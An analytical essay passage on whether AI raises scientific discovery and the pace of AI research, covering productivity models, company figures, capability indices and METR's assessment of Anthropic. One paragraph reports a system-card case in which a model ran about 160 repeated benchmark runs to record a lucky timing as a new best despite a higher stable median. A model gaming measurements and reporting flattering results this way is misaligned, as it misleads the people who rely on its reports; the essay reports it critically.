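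Some concentration is useful too, because several teams working on one problem can check each other's results. It becomes harmful if it keeps scientists from looking for a better theory. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI models to the old Earth-centered system of astronomy. Astronomers kept that system accurate by adding more small circles to the planets' paths, so better predictions alone would never have led them to put the Sun at the center. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a recent example in which researchers trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits. The model predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity.

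### Rewards for quantity

Scientists also publish many papers because universities reward them for it. A hiring committee can count a candidate's papers in minutes, but learning which ones mattered may take decades. *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, a study of more than 120 million papers, argues that publication and citation counts have become targets and so are no longer good measures, an example of Goodhart's law.

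AI can strengthen this incentive even for scientists who would prefer ambitious work. Suppose a scientist can spend three years either writing six safe papers or pursuing a risky idea that would produce one paper at best. If AI doubles the speed of the safe work but doesn't help with the risky idea, pursuing the risky idea means giving up 12 papers instead of six. Narayanan and Kapoor cite evidence that biomedical researchers were already favoring experiments on molecules known to be important over riskier ones, and that this tendency was growing.

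More papers can still mean more discoveries, since scientists often can't tell in advance which project will matter. Universities also rewarded quantity long before AI, so these rewards can't explain a recent change unless AI has made it easier to respond to them. AI may eventually weaken the incentive to publish more. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some AI researchers now co-author nearly 100 papers a year. When anyone can produce papers at that rate, a long publication list shows little about a candidate, and committees may have to look at something else, which scientists will then have a reason to game.

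### Mathematics after the paradox

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which had been posted there, was about the language models of July 2025, while AI companies' predictions were about very different future systems. By November 2026, the claim that progress is constant or slowing no longer fit mathematics, where AI had helped solve two Millennium problems in three months.

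Jones's model can explain this. In September 2025, Jones named pure mathematics and software design as fields where very capable AI could multiply progress enormously, because they consist almost entirely of thinking. Mathematics has since followed that prediction much more closely than software. This may be because a computer can check a proof once the AI finishes it, whereas somebody has to decide whether to release a program, which then needs users. Easy checking isn't enough to speed up progress, as Stockfish's unchanged rate of improvement shows, but without it a backlog forms quickly.

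AI relieves some causes of the gap between output and discovery and worsens others. It adds research effort, which helps when ideas get harder to find, and it removes the bottlenecks in any task it can take over, including checking results when a computer can do that. Where people must check the results, AI lengthens their queue. It also makes chasing publication counts easier, and it may narrow the range of topics, though the evidence for that is weaker. A drug company and a mathematics department could therefore use the same AI model and see very different changes in their discovery rates.

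Mathematicians may still face a bottleneck in understanding the new proofs. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the purpose of proving theorems was to help people understand mathematics. Early in his career, Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers. Graduate students then stopped studying the subject because his papers were hard to follow and there was little credit left to win, although plenty of interesting questions remained. AI could drive people away from whole fields in the same way if it proves their most famous conjectures without producing anything people can read. So far, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had the opposite effect on at least Rubinstein, who quickly drafted a guide to it.

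## From researchers' output to the pace of AI progress

AI companies have a special reason to care whether extra output leads to extra discoveries, because their discoveries improve the tools that produce the output. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much code their staff write with AI, how many experiments they run and how much more they think they get done. To work out the pace of AI progress from these figures, someone has to estimate first how much more valuable a researcher's work as a whole has become, and then how much faster AI improves as a result.

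Measuring how fast new models improve would be simpler, but METR (2026) points out that this reveals an acceleration only once the improved models exist, and that crediting AI with the acceleration requires separating out the effects of human research and computing power. An estimate based on researchers' output could give an earlier warning.

### What the companies have published

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code into the shared codebase per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025.

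If Claude's share were exactly 80%, the lines it didn't write would come to 1.6 times everything the typical engineer merged in 2024. That would be odd at a company where some people have stopped writing code by hand. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's code, and that the remainder includes code generated automatically by other software. The share is also a poor measure of speed because it can't exceed 100%, however much code Claude writes.

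Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding. Many of its staff think Claude's code, which was worse than human code in late 2025, had become about as good by mid-2026.

In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much AI helped them. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model, as they would have without AI. The question was about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it is close to METR's uplift on old tasks, which should be a lower limit on value uplift. If the answers were accurate, four would be a cautious estimate, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR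 found evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same factor of about 1.5 as the developers in METR's first trial, they produced about 2.7 times as much.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much the company's researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000.

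All of these figures measure inputs, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea still adds a full day to the total. The number of experiments per experimenter, which is closer to a result, reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, which would let people run more experiments even without AI's help. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

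AI companies may want to look fast to investors and recruits, but OpenAI's motives seem mixed. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily at about the same time.

OpenAI published a follow-up with the same main title on November 18. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists lines of code and experiments as "outputs" alongside an index of model capability, although a company can greatly increase the first two without its models improving any faster. Udinmwen (2026) gives some of the new figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained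 model). If a project needed one such check and one such coding task, and success on one didn't affect the other, agents would complete both only about 20% of the time.

### From code to a researcher's work

Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what Anthropic's eightfold figure implies about the first step, value uplift. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The model divides research into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. If β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI, the value of their work is

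value = code^β × other work^(1 − β).

Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the other work unchanged. The value uplift U is then

U = M^β.

If researchers spent half their time coding, U would be 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83. With M = 2, the same model gives the 41% gain in value for METR's hypothetical engineer, who doubled the number of pull requests.

The formula assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on code, however cheap it becomes. In reality, this depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, which is low when extra code is of little use without more of the other work. It would be natural to expect the answer to depend heavily on σ, but Kwa found that it hardly does:

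| Elasticity of substitution, σ | How many times as fast coding must be | Hours of coding in an eight-hour day | Value uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 0.3 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 1.4 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 3.07 |

Every row describes a researcher who used to code for four hours a day and now produces eight times as much code. At σ = 0.5, the researcher quickly has all the code that the other work can use, and so cuts coding to 1.4 hours. Producing eight times as much code in that time requires AI to make coding 23 times as fast. At σ = 2, code is so useful that the researcher codes for 6.6 hours, and AI needs to make coding only 4.8 times as fast. The value comes out about the same in both cases because the larger speed-up applies to less useful work.

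That it comes out so nearly the same is partly luck. Kwa shows that moving σ a little away from 1 changes the logarithm of U by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)² ÷ 2 − ln M] × (σ − 1).

The bracketed term is zero when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.4, and Anthropic happened to report 8. If it had reported 20, the same model would give a value uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2. If the amount of code keeps growing, the estimate will therefore become less certain.

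The value uplift depends much more on the share of time spent on code than on σ. Kwa sets this share at 50% because that is roughly the median of what people consider reasonable. A share of 30% would give a value uplift of 1.9, and a share of 70% would give 4.3.

In a study of GitHub developers by Demirer and colleagues, lines of code rose 17.3-fold but releases rose only 1.3-fold. By Kwa's formula, that rise in code would make the developers' work 4.2 times as valuable. The formula should be used with caution because Kwa's model assumes that people write extra code only when it is the best use of their time, and the GitHub results suggest that much of that code never reaches users.

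### Wordy and barely useful code

AI can write more lines of code than a person would to do the same job. Kwa calculates that the finished changes of ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial contained about 1.83 times as many lines when the developers could use AI, though with so few developers the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the value uplift from 2.83 to 2.1.

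Kwa doubts that wordy AI code inflates the figure by much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's code per person reached 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, then rose to 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. AI was already writing most of the code when the figure was 2.5, and newer models don't seem much wordier, so most of the later increase must have another cause.

AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speed-up for important code is the cube root of the speed-up for unimportant code. If AI makes unimportant code 22.6 times as fast to write, it makes important code 2.8 times as fast. Under this assumption, the value uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7 across the mixtures that Kwa finds plausible, or between 1.8 and 2.1 with the correction for wordiness as well.

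Some code adds almost nothing. METR (2026) imagines a researcher building an interactive dashboard because AI makes it quick, and people at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. If half of Anthropic's code were worthless, the effective value of M would be 4 and the value uplift would be 2. If three quarters were worthless, the uplift would be 1.4. Kwa thinks such low values are unlikely, because even barely useful code has to be worth the little time it takes. But people don't always use their time well, and Kwa acknowledges that coding with agents can be fun.

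People also have to review the code, and Anthropic reports that this has become a bottleneck. Other companies have the same problem, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, which draws on a study of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. If reviewing took a fifth of the time Anthropic's researchers used to have for other work, the value uplift would fall from 2.83 to 2.53.

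Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the value uplift would be 3.2, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guesses only 1.55, with low confidence. In Kwa's formula, that would mean that eight times as much code was worth 2.4 times as much. Dividing eight by 1.83 to adjust for wordiness and then reducing the result by 45% gives 2.4. Greenblatt's guess is more pessimistic than Kwa's but not absurd, so a reasonable range for early to mid-2026 is from about 1.5 to 3.

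### From a researcher's work to AI progress

Researchers who work faster still have to share the same computers. Greenblatt represents this with the formula

research progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45,

where labor is how fast everyone works and compute is the computing power available for experiments. If both double, progress doubles. If only labor doubles, progress is 1.46 times as fast, because people spend more of their time waiting for experiments. The exponent on labor, 0.55, is the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers' work.

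With Kwa's value uplift of 2.83, research progress becomes 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of 2^(1 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 3.5.

These figures cover only progress from research, such as better algorithms. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which Greenblatt credits with about a third of AI progress. If AI doesn't speed up that third, an uplift of 2.83 makes research progress 1.77 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓ ≈ 1.5 times as fast, so both figures can be quoted from the same model without contradiction. Doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of about 5.3.

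Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. Roughly, a model crosses it if it lets the company fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published in April, concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold. Staff reported an average uplift of about 4, and the card estimated that doubling the pace of progress would need an uplift roughly ten times as large.

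If an uplift of 40 only doubles the pace of progress, the exponent must be ln 2 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.19, about a third of Greenblatt's. The table shows how much the result depends on the exponent, assuming all progress comes from research.

| Exponent on labor | Pace with an uplift of 1.55 | Pace with 2.83 | Pace with 4 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (implied by the system card) | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.30 | about 40 |
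| 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 10 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.27 | 1.77 | 2.14 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.36 | 2.07 | 2.64 | 2.7 |

A fourfold uplift in researchers' output could put Anthropic well past a doubling of the pace of AI progress or well short of one, depending on the exponent that relates the two. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible and is very skeptical of Anthropic's claim. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the exponent, and neither side has published a direct measurement of it.

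### Evidence about the exponent

The two sides may be closer than they look from the exponents 0.19 and 0.55. Suppose Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 but the true figure was 1.55, as Greenblatt guesses. Ten times the observed uplift would then be 15.5 instead of 40. Suppose also that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs. Research then has to go 2.5 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. The exponent becomes ln 2.5 ÷ ln 15.5 ≈ 0.33, which is within Greenblatt's range.

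Diminishing returns may also explain some of the gap. Greenblatt's formula describes the pace at one moment, before faster research has used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's card cites diminishing returns to research effort over time as one reason to expect that doubling everyone's productivity would fall far short of doubling progress. An exponent estimated from a year or two of progress should therefore be lower than one that describes a single week.

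Spending patterns also provide evidence about the exponents. If the formula is right and a company divides its research budget optimally, each input's share of the budget equals its exponent. A company that spent $4 on computing power for every $1 on researchers would be acting as if the exponent on labor were 0.2. But spending more on salaries adds researchers, whereas AI makes existing researchers faster. Greenblatt considers the speedup much more useful, which makes sense because doubling researchers' speed requires less extra coordination than doubling their number. If so, the budget share would understate the exponent for AI's help.

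An accidental experiment at OpenAI suggests that computing power was scarce. On August 7, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its new Astra model, for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers used more on other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if computing power was holding them back. However, the episode doesn't show how valuable those experiments were, and an exponent of 0.55 is also quite consistent with scarce computing power.

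Other evidence from OpenAI suggests that people's time was scarce too. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. A company could learn more by randomly assigning teams either extra computing power or extra use of agents and comparing what they achieved.

Computing power is also growing, which makes it harder to tell how much of a speedup in research comes from AI. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which alone would multiply research effort by 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6. If computing power rose eightfold and value uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's help with labor would account for only a factor of two.

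A company whose researchers become more productive also has a reason to buy more computers for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's formula to argue that accounting for growth in computing lowers AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from the 80% that METR estimated in November to less than half. The dispute is partly about definitions, because computers bought only because AI had made researchers faster are arguably also an effect of AI.

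### Looking for AI's own contributions

If AI were doing a large share of the research, its developers should be able to point to discoveries it had made. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the company reconstructed the whole timeline and found it less clear who deserved the credit.

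The system card acknowledges some selection bias in this finding. Anthropic investigated claims that looked impressive, which closer study is more likely to weaken than strengthen, and nobody re-examined contributions that had seemed minor. The finding is still a good reason not to take early reports of AI discoveries at face value, especially from people excited about a new tool.

The card also shows how AI can inflate a count of experiments. A user asked Mythos Preview to make some code run faster. After finishing the useful work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes gave the stable median as about 7.58. OpenAI's measure of experiments per experimenter would count these extra runs as a large increase in the user's productivity.

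AI does much better when a task has a clear goal and a reliable score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so a 52-fold speed-up here doesn't mean that real training runs have become 52 times as fast.

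Claude agents also did well on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

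An outside group tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found only two. Finding those four was estimated to take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it ran short of time and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic notes that this problem may have been unusually easy to check.

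Together, the tests suggest that Kwa is too pessimistic in assuming that AI helps only with code, since AI can run and interpret some experiments. They are much weaker evidence that it can replace the people who decide what to try.

Anthropic looked at those decisions more directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, then asked various models what they would have done. A Claude judge, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so this result doesn't show that the model has better judgment than they do. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

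Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress a great deal even if it lacks good judgment. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But people would still have to decide which experiments should get computing power, and those decisions matter more as experiments become easier to set up.

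### Measuring instead of guessing

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Some concern safety, such as how many defects in AI-generated work get past human review. Several others would replace guesses with measurements in the estimate of AI progress from code output.

Automatic time tracking would show how researchers divide their days. In Kwa's model, a researcher who now codes for 1.4 hours a day has a very different σ from one who codes for 6.6 hours. Records from before AI would also settle β, which matters more. But tracking raises privacy concerns, and few companies are likely to have good records from 2024.

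Chan and colleagues also propose reporting the share of a company's research spending that goes to computing power, which would help narrow down the exponent. They interpret a rising share as a possible sign of automation, but the share could also rise because chips became more expensive. A breakdown of how the company uses its computing power would help distinguish these explanations, since automation should shift more of it toward running AI agents inside the company. The number of researchers is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues treat a fall in that number as a sign of automation, but a company might instead hire more researchers if AI makes each of them more valuable.

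Their staff surveys would ask about different kinds of research task and compare teams, such as those working on safety and those training new models. Greenblatt adds that a company should publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means than from a representative sample. Choosing respondents this way would probably improve the answers, though people who volunteer to think about uplift may also have stronger opinions about it.

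Compute efficiency is the metric that comes closest to discovery. It measures how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a given level of performance. If reaching the same test score takes half as much computing power as last year, efficiency has doubled. Extra code raises this figure only if it leads to better methods.

Analysts could also use compute efficiency to test the competing exponents. Suppose efficiency had been improving threefold a year before AI began to help, and researchers' value uplift is 2.83. With Greenblatt's exponent, a year would now bring 1.77 years of progress at the old pace, so efficiency would improve by a factor of 3^1.77, or about 7. With an exponent of 0.19, it would improve by a factor of only 3.8. Even rough measurements could distinguish these predictions, provided that analysts also allow for growth in the computing power available for experiments.

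Companies hold most of the necessary data. OpenAI's November report covers how its researchers spend their time and how much its agents cost compared with human labor. Outsiders can only roughly estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect individual companies, but they could hide a single company whose research had sped up far more than the rest.

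## Measuring the pace of AI progress directly

Any estimate based on researchers' output depends on an exponent that nobody has measured directly. A top-down estimate avoids that exponent by starting from the finished models. Analysts score each model, plot the scores against time and check whether the line has become steeper. If it has, they still have to work out how much of the change AI caused.

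### One score from many tests

A single test can't measure the pace of progress for long, because models soon go from failing nearly all of its questions to answering nearly all of them. A capability index combines many tests into one score per model. The usual method is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It assumes that the chance of a model answering a question correctly is

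P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance and a model one unit below it has a 27% chance. If a is 3, those chances are 95% and 5%.

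The table shows an invented series of models whose ability rises by one unit a year. Each model takes an easy test (b = 0) and a hard one (b = 6), both with a = 1.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, θ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Score on the easy test | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Score on the hard test | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

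Progress would seem to be slowing to a stop if judged by the easy test alone, and speeding up if judged by the hard one alone. An index avoids both mistakes by finding the values that best fit all the scores together for each model's ability and each test's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones). Models don't need scores on every test, as long as there is enough overlap in the tests used for different models.

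Epoch AI publishes the best-known index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's adaptation, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, while most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks link Epoch's data to Anthropic's, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

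The units of such an index are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on a mathematics index, to match the scale of the ECI. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% better, just as 23°C isn't 15% hotter than 20°C. But a room can warm twice as fast as before, and people use these indices to make that kind of comparison.

The comparison also assumes that a point means the same everywhere on the scale, which is hardest to check at the top. Anthropic found in April 2026 that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. In the invented example, raising ability from 5 to 6 adds only about four correct answers on an easy test of 1,000 questions, so a handful of questions with wrong answer keys could hide the improvement completely.

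### Anthropic's slope ratio

The slope ratio is the recent yearly gain on a capability index divided by the earlier yearly gain. To calculate it, Anthropic keeps only its models that set a new high score, chooses one of them as a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. In April, Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got slope ratios ranging from 1.86 to 4.3.

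A single unusually good model can produce a range like this. Suppose a company releases a model every quarter, with scores of 100, 103, 106, 109, 112, 115, 118 and then 128. The table measures the gain from the first model to the last on each side of the breakpoint.

| Model chosen as the breakpoint | Earlier gain per quarter | Recent gain per quarter | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that scored 118 | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
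| The one that scored 115 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| The one that scored 112 | 3 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

All three ratios describe the same eight models, and none shows whether the pace has changed for good. If the next model scores 131, the company had one big success and then went back to its old pace, whereas a score of 138 would mean the faster pace had at least lasted another quarter. Anthropic acknowledged it didn't know whether its own trend would continue.

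Anthropic also checked the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models, and by recalculating the index as it would have looked at each earlier release. The size of the bend varied a lot between these checks. The company was most worried about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

Anthropic gave four reasons for not crediting AI with a doubling of the pace. Two were discussed above: its staff's reported uplift was too small, and early claims of major discoveries by the model proved overstated on inspection. The most direct reason was that Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and found that they had made their advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company admitted that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in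 public, because the details were commercially sensitive.

The remaining reason was that a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. Mythos Preview's contribution would only show up in its successors' scores. The reasoning is correct, but it also means that the index gives only a late warning.

AI could be contributing a lot to progress even if the index rises at a constant pace. If ideas for improving AI are getting harder to find, progress would slow without help, and AI's contribution could be what keeps the pace constant. This weakens Anthropic's case that the index is most useful for ruling things out, which assumes that if capabilities aren't accelerating, AI can't be accelerating them.

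In May, the outside reviewer METR (2026) examined an argument about automated research from Anthropic's February risk report. METR judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, although it agreed with the conclusion for other reasons. One objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

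### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Nine days after Anthropic published its slope ratios, Epoch AI reported on whether AI progress in general had sped up. It used the ECI, METR's time horizon, and two other indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. A model's time horizon is how long people take to complete software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

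Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest reached infinity at a finite date. Others bent once, curved gently upward or grew exponentially. Choosing the curve that best fits past data would be a mistake, because a more flexible curve can always fit at least as well, even if its extra bends only follow noise.

Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted scores they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with the scores from the following months. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison, continuing until the data ran out. The main measure was the root mean square error over six months, which gives large misses extra weight. A curve that missed two models by 3 and 4 points would have an error of √((9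 + 16) ÷ 2) ≈ 3.5.

With so few models, one lucky prediction could decide which curve ranked first. Epoch checked by leaving out each observation in turn, and counted any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best. It also prepared the data in four different ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can look as if it is progressing faster. Its broad conclusions stayed the same.

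Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to earlier kinds of model. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't tell whether the pace increased once and then held steady or keeps increasing.

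Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't been training models to work under those conditions. The faster trend may therefore apply mainly to the skills that companies work on. Alternatively, progress on WeirdML may have accelerated without Epoch being able to detect it, because only about a year of the data predates reasoning models.

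The time horizon can also misrepresent the pace of progress, because difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model series improved steadily, its time horizon would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then more slowly, which would look like a slowdown in progress.

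Epoch's result is good evidence that AI progress sped up around 2024, but not that AI caused the speedup. The change came with a new way of training models, when coding agents were still too weak to do much research, so a human idea can produce a sharp and lasting acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic let METR look inside the company, and METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analyzing the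 data.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Midway through the work, Anthropic also withdrew from a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the work, so a colleague reviewed that person's contribution.

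METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. The published part of the evidence is mostly AECI scores, including scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released:

| What the estimate uses | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
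| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The second row is more worrying than the confidence interval in the first. The interval covers only the uncertainty left after choosing a method, and reasonable analysts could choose methods that give almost no acceleration.

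METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make them a poor comparison for Anthropic. The two figures also measure somewhat different things, since one company can speed up by more than the whole industry does.

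METR relied most on evidence that it can't publish. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to publish its main conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

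Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like. They have some reason to, since METR criticized Anthropic's reasoning in May and has openly described the awkward parts of this assessment. But METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions.

One unredacted comparison suggests that Anthropic's public statements were somewhat cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of 2. In the version it kept private, its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested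 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

### How much of it was AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that it is very unsure. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It reports that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

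News reports tended to conflate the total acceleration with AI's share of it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR as claiming that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, but METR's factor of two covers all causes. AI's own effect is measured by the AI progress multiplier, which is the actual pace divided by what the pace would be without AI's help. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

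| Total acceleration | Multiplier if AI caused all of it | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

AI gave a little help before October 2025, but these figures assume it gave none, so the real multipliers are probably a little higher. Within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, AI could be doing anything from modestly speeding up progress to more than doubling its pace.

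The first rival explanation for the acceleration is that computing power grew faster than before, since steady growth would make the line rise without bending it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. That doesn't rule out the compute researchers use for experiments, which is the basis of Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share.

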